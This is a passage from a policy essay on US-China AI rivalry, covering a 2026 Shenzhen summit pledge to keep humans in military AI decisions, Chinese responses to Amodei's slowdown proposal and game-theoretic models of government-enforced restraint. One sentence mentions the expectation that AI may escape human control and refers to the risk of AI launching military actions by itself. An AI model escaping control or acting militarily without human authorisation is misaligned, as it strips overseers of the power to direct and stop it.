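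The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safeguards and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

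An incident channel and a promise to keep humans in command require little sacrifice, because neither government wants an AI to start a war without its permission and neither measure slows research. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his view that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. The talks are good evidence that the two rivals can agree when neither has to give up any of its position, but they provide no evidence that the two could agree on the pace of AI development.

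The channel could still be useful later, because governments that already report incidents to each other would find it easier to discuss what counts as a breach. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

### China's reply to the slowdown proposal

Chinese officials treated Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic would profit from the restrictions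 because it competes with Chinese open models.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see no real difference between Amodei and his American opponents, since both want the United States to stay ahead. The experts exaggerate, because a slowdown would reduce the danger to China too. But their complaint about timing is fair, because a government that froze its position while its rival tried to improve its own would be accepting second place. At a high *r*, it would refuse to freeze even if it feared an accident.

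None of these statements includes an offer to slow Chinese development. At Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation as long as the United States refuses it. China's willingness to accept a limit would become clear only if an American president dropped the demand for a wider lead and proposed a limit on both countries.

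### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

The limit on slowing down matters only if falling behind would be a disaster. Amodei argues that it would be, because Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls this argument "more asserted than demonstrated".

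Bauschard asks what the lead would consist of, since one country could have the best model while the other had better robots, more factories or wider use of AI in its army. A drone needs minerals, components, energy and trained crews as well as software. A lead would matter if, say, China could attack American weapons systems with software that American defenders could neither detect nor stop, but a higher place in a ranking of models is not evidence of that ability. Bauschard also finds it odd that Amodei expects AI to escape human control when he discusses safety, but to obey governments when he discusses China.

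Trying to stay far ahead is also dangerous. A large American lead might make China think it has little time to act, and Bauschard cites a 2025 report which warned that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* similarly argues that an earlier essay by Amodei ignores the security dilemma. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a group of democracies cannot inspect places outside it where risks may arise. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, by contrast, were meant to cover rivals as well as allies.

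Supporters of Amodei can reply that nobody can demonstrate the effect of a lead before someone has one, and that waiting for proof could be fatal if the first decisive lead proves permanent. Bauschard accepts part of this argument and agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. Leads of a few months have not let the leader coerce its rivals so far, though they might if AI sped up research enough.

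Amodei's claim about accidents needs fewer assumptions than his claim about drones. If a careless Chinese project could cause a catastrophe, American restraint would not prevent it, whether or not China could use its lead to dominate anyone. But this danger is a reason to want China in an agreement, and sharing safety research with China would also reduce it. It is a weak reason to want a larger American lead, unless that lead would buy time for safety work or let the winner stop everyone else's projects.

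### The state as an enforcer with its own aims

Rivalry with China makes it harder for American companies to slow down, but it also gives their government a reason to take control of them. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration pressured Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). No competitor could have made Anthropic do that. If the government applied the same power equally to every company, none would have to fear being cheated by the others. In the first assurance game, two companies with an *r* of 0.1 each needed 78% confidence that the other would slow down. If the law required both to slow down, they would only need to trust the government to enforce it.

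However, the government then decides how much restraint there is, and it may care more about relative gains than the companies do. Suppose the companies have an *r* of 0.1 towards each other, the government has an *r* of 0.5 towards China, and the payoffs are the same in both contests. In that game, joint restraint survives only if *r* is below 0.25. The companies could therefore sustain a slowdown between themselves if China did not matter, but their government would prefer to race.

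A state with this motive would also choose different limits. Disabling a public model keeps it away from foreign hackers and stops rivals from learning from it, while the company can keep using it internally. Stronger protection for model weights and bans on foreign customers have a similar effect. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that AI companies have a responsibility to put national security first, and that Anthropic bars majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models. All these measures hurt American companies somewhat and China more. A cap on training runs mostly slows the country that imposes it, so a government worried about China's gains will be much more reluctant to adopt one.

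Some safety measures also serve national advantage. Better security protects a country's lead and keeps dangerous models from thieves, and embedded evaluators can check for sabotage as well as careless training. Companies that want a government to enforce restraint will probably get these measures first. But the state could limit what companies sell while continuing its own military projects in secret, which would remove the commercial pressure to race but leave much of the risk. Liu Shaoshan, one of the researchers who replied to Amodei in the Global Times, argues that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Chinese leaders would then have trouble believing that any limit on Anthropic or OpenAI was only about safety.

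An agreement with China to stop training a model would require both governments to have the power to stop their own companies. The American president would have to be able to promise that American companies will comply, and Xi would have to be able to promise the same for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Rules that let the American government inspect and halt domestic training would therefore give it something to offer China, even if it first adopted them to stay ahead.
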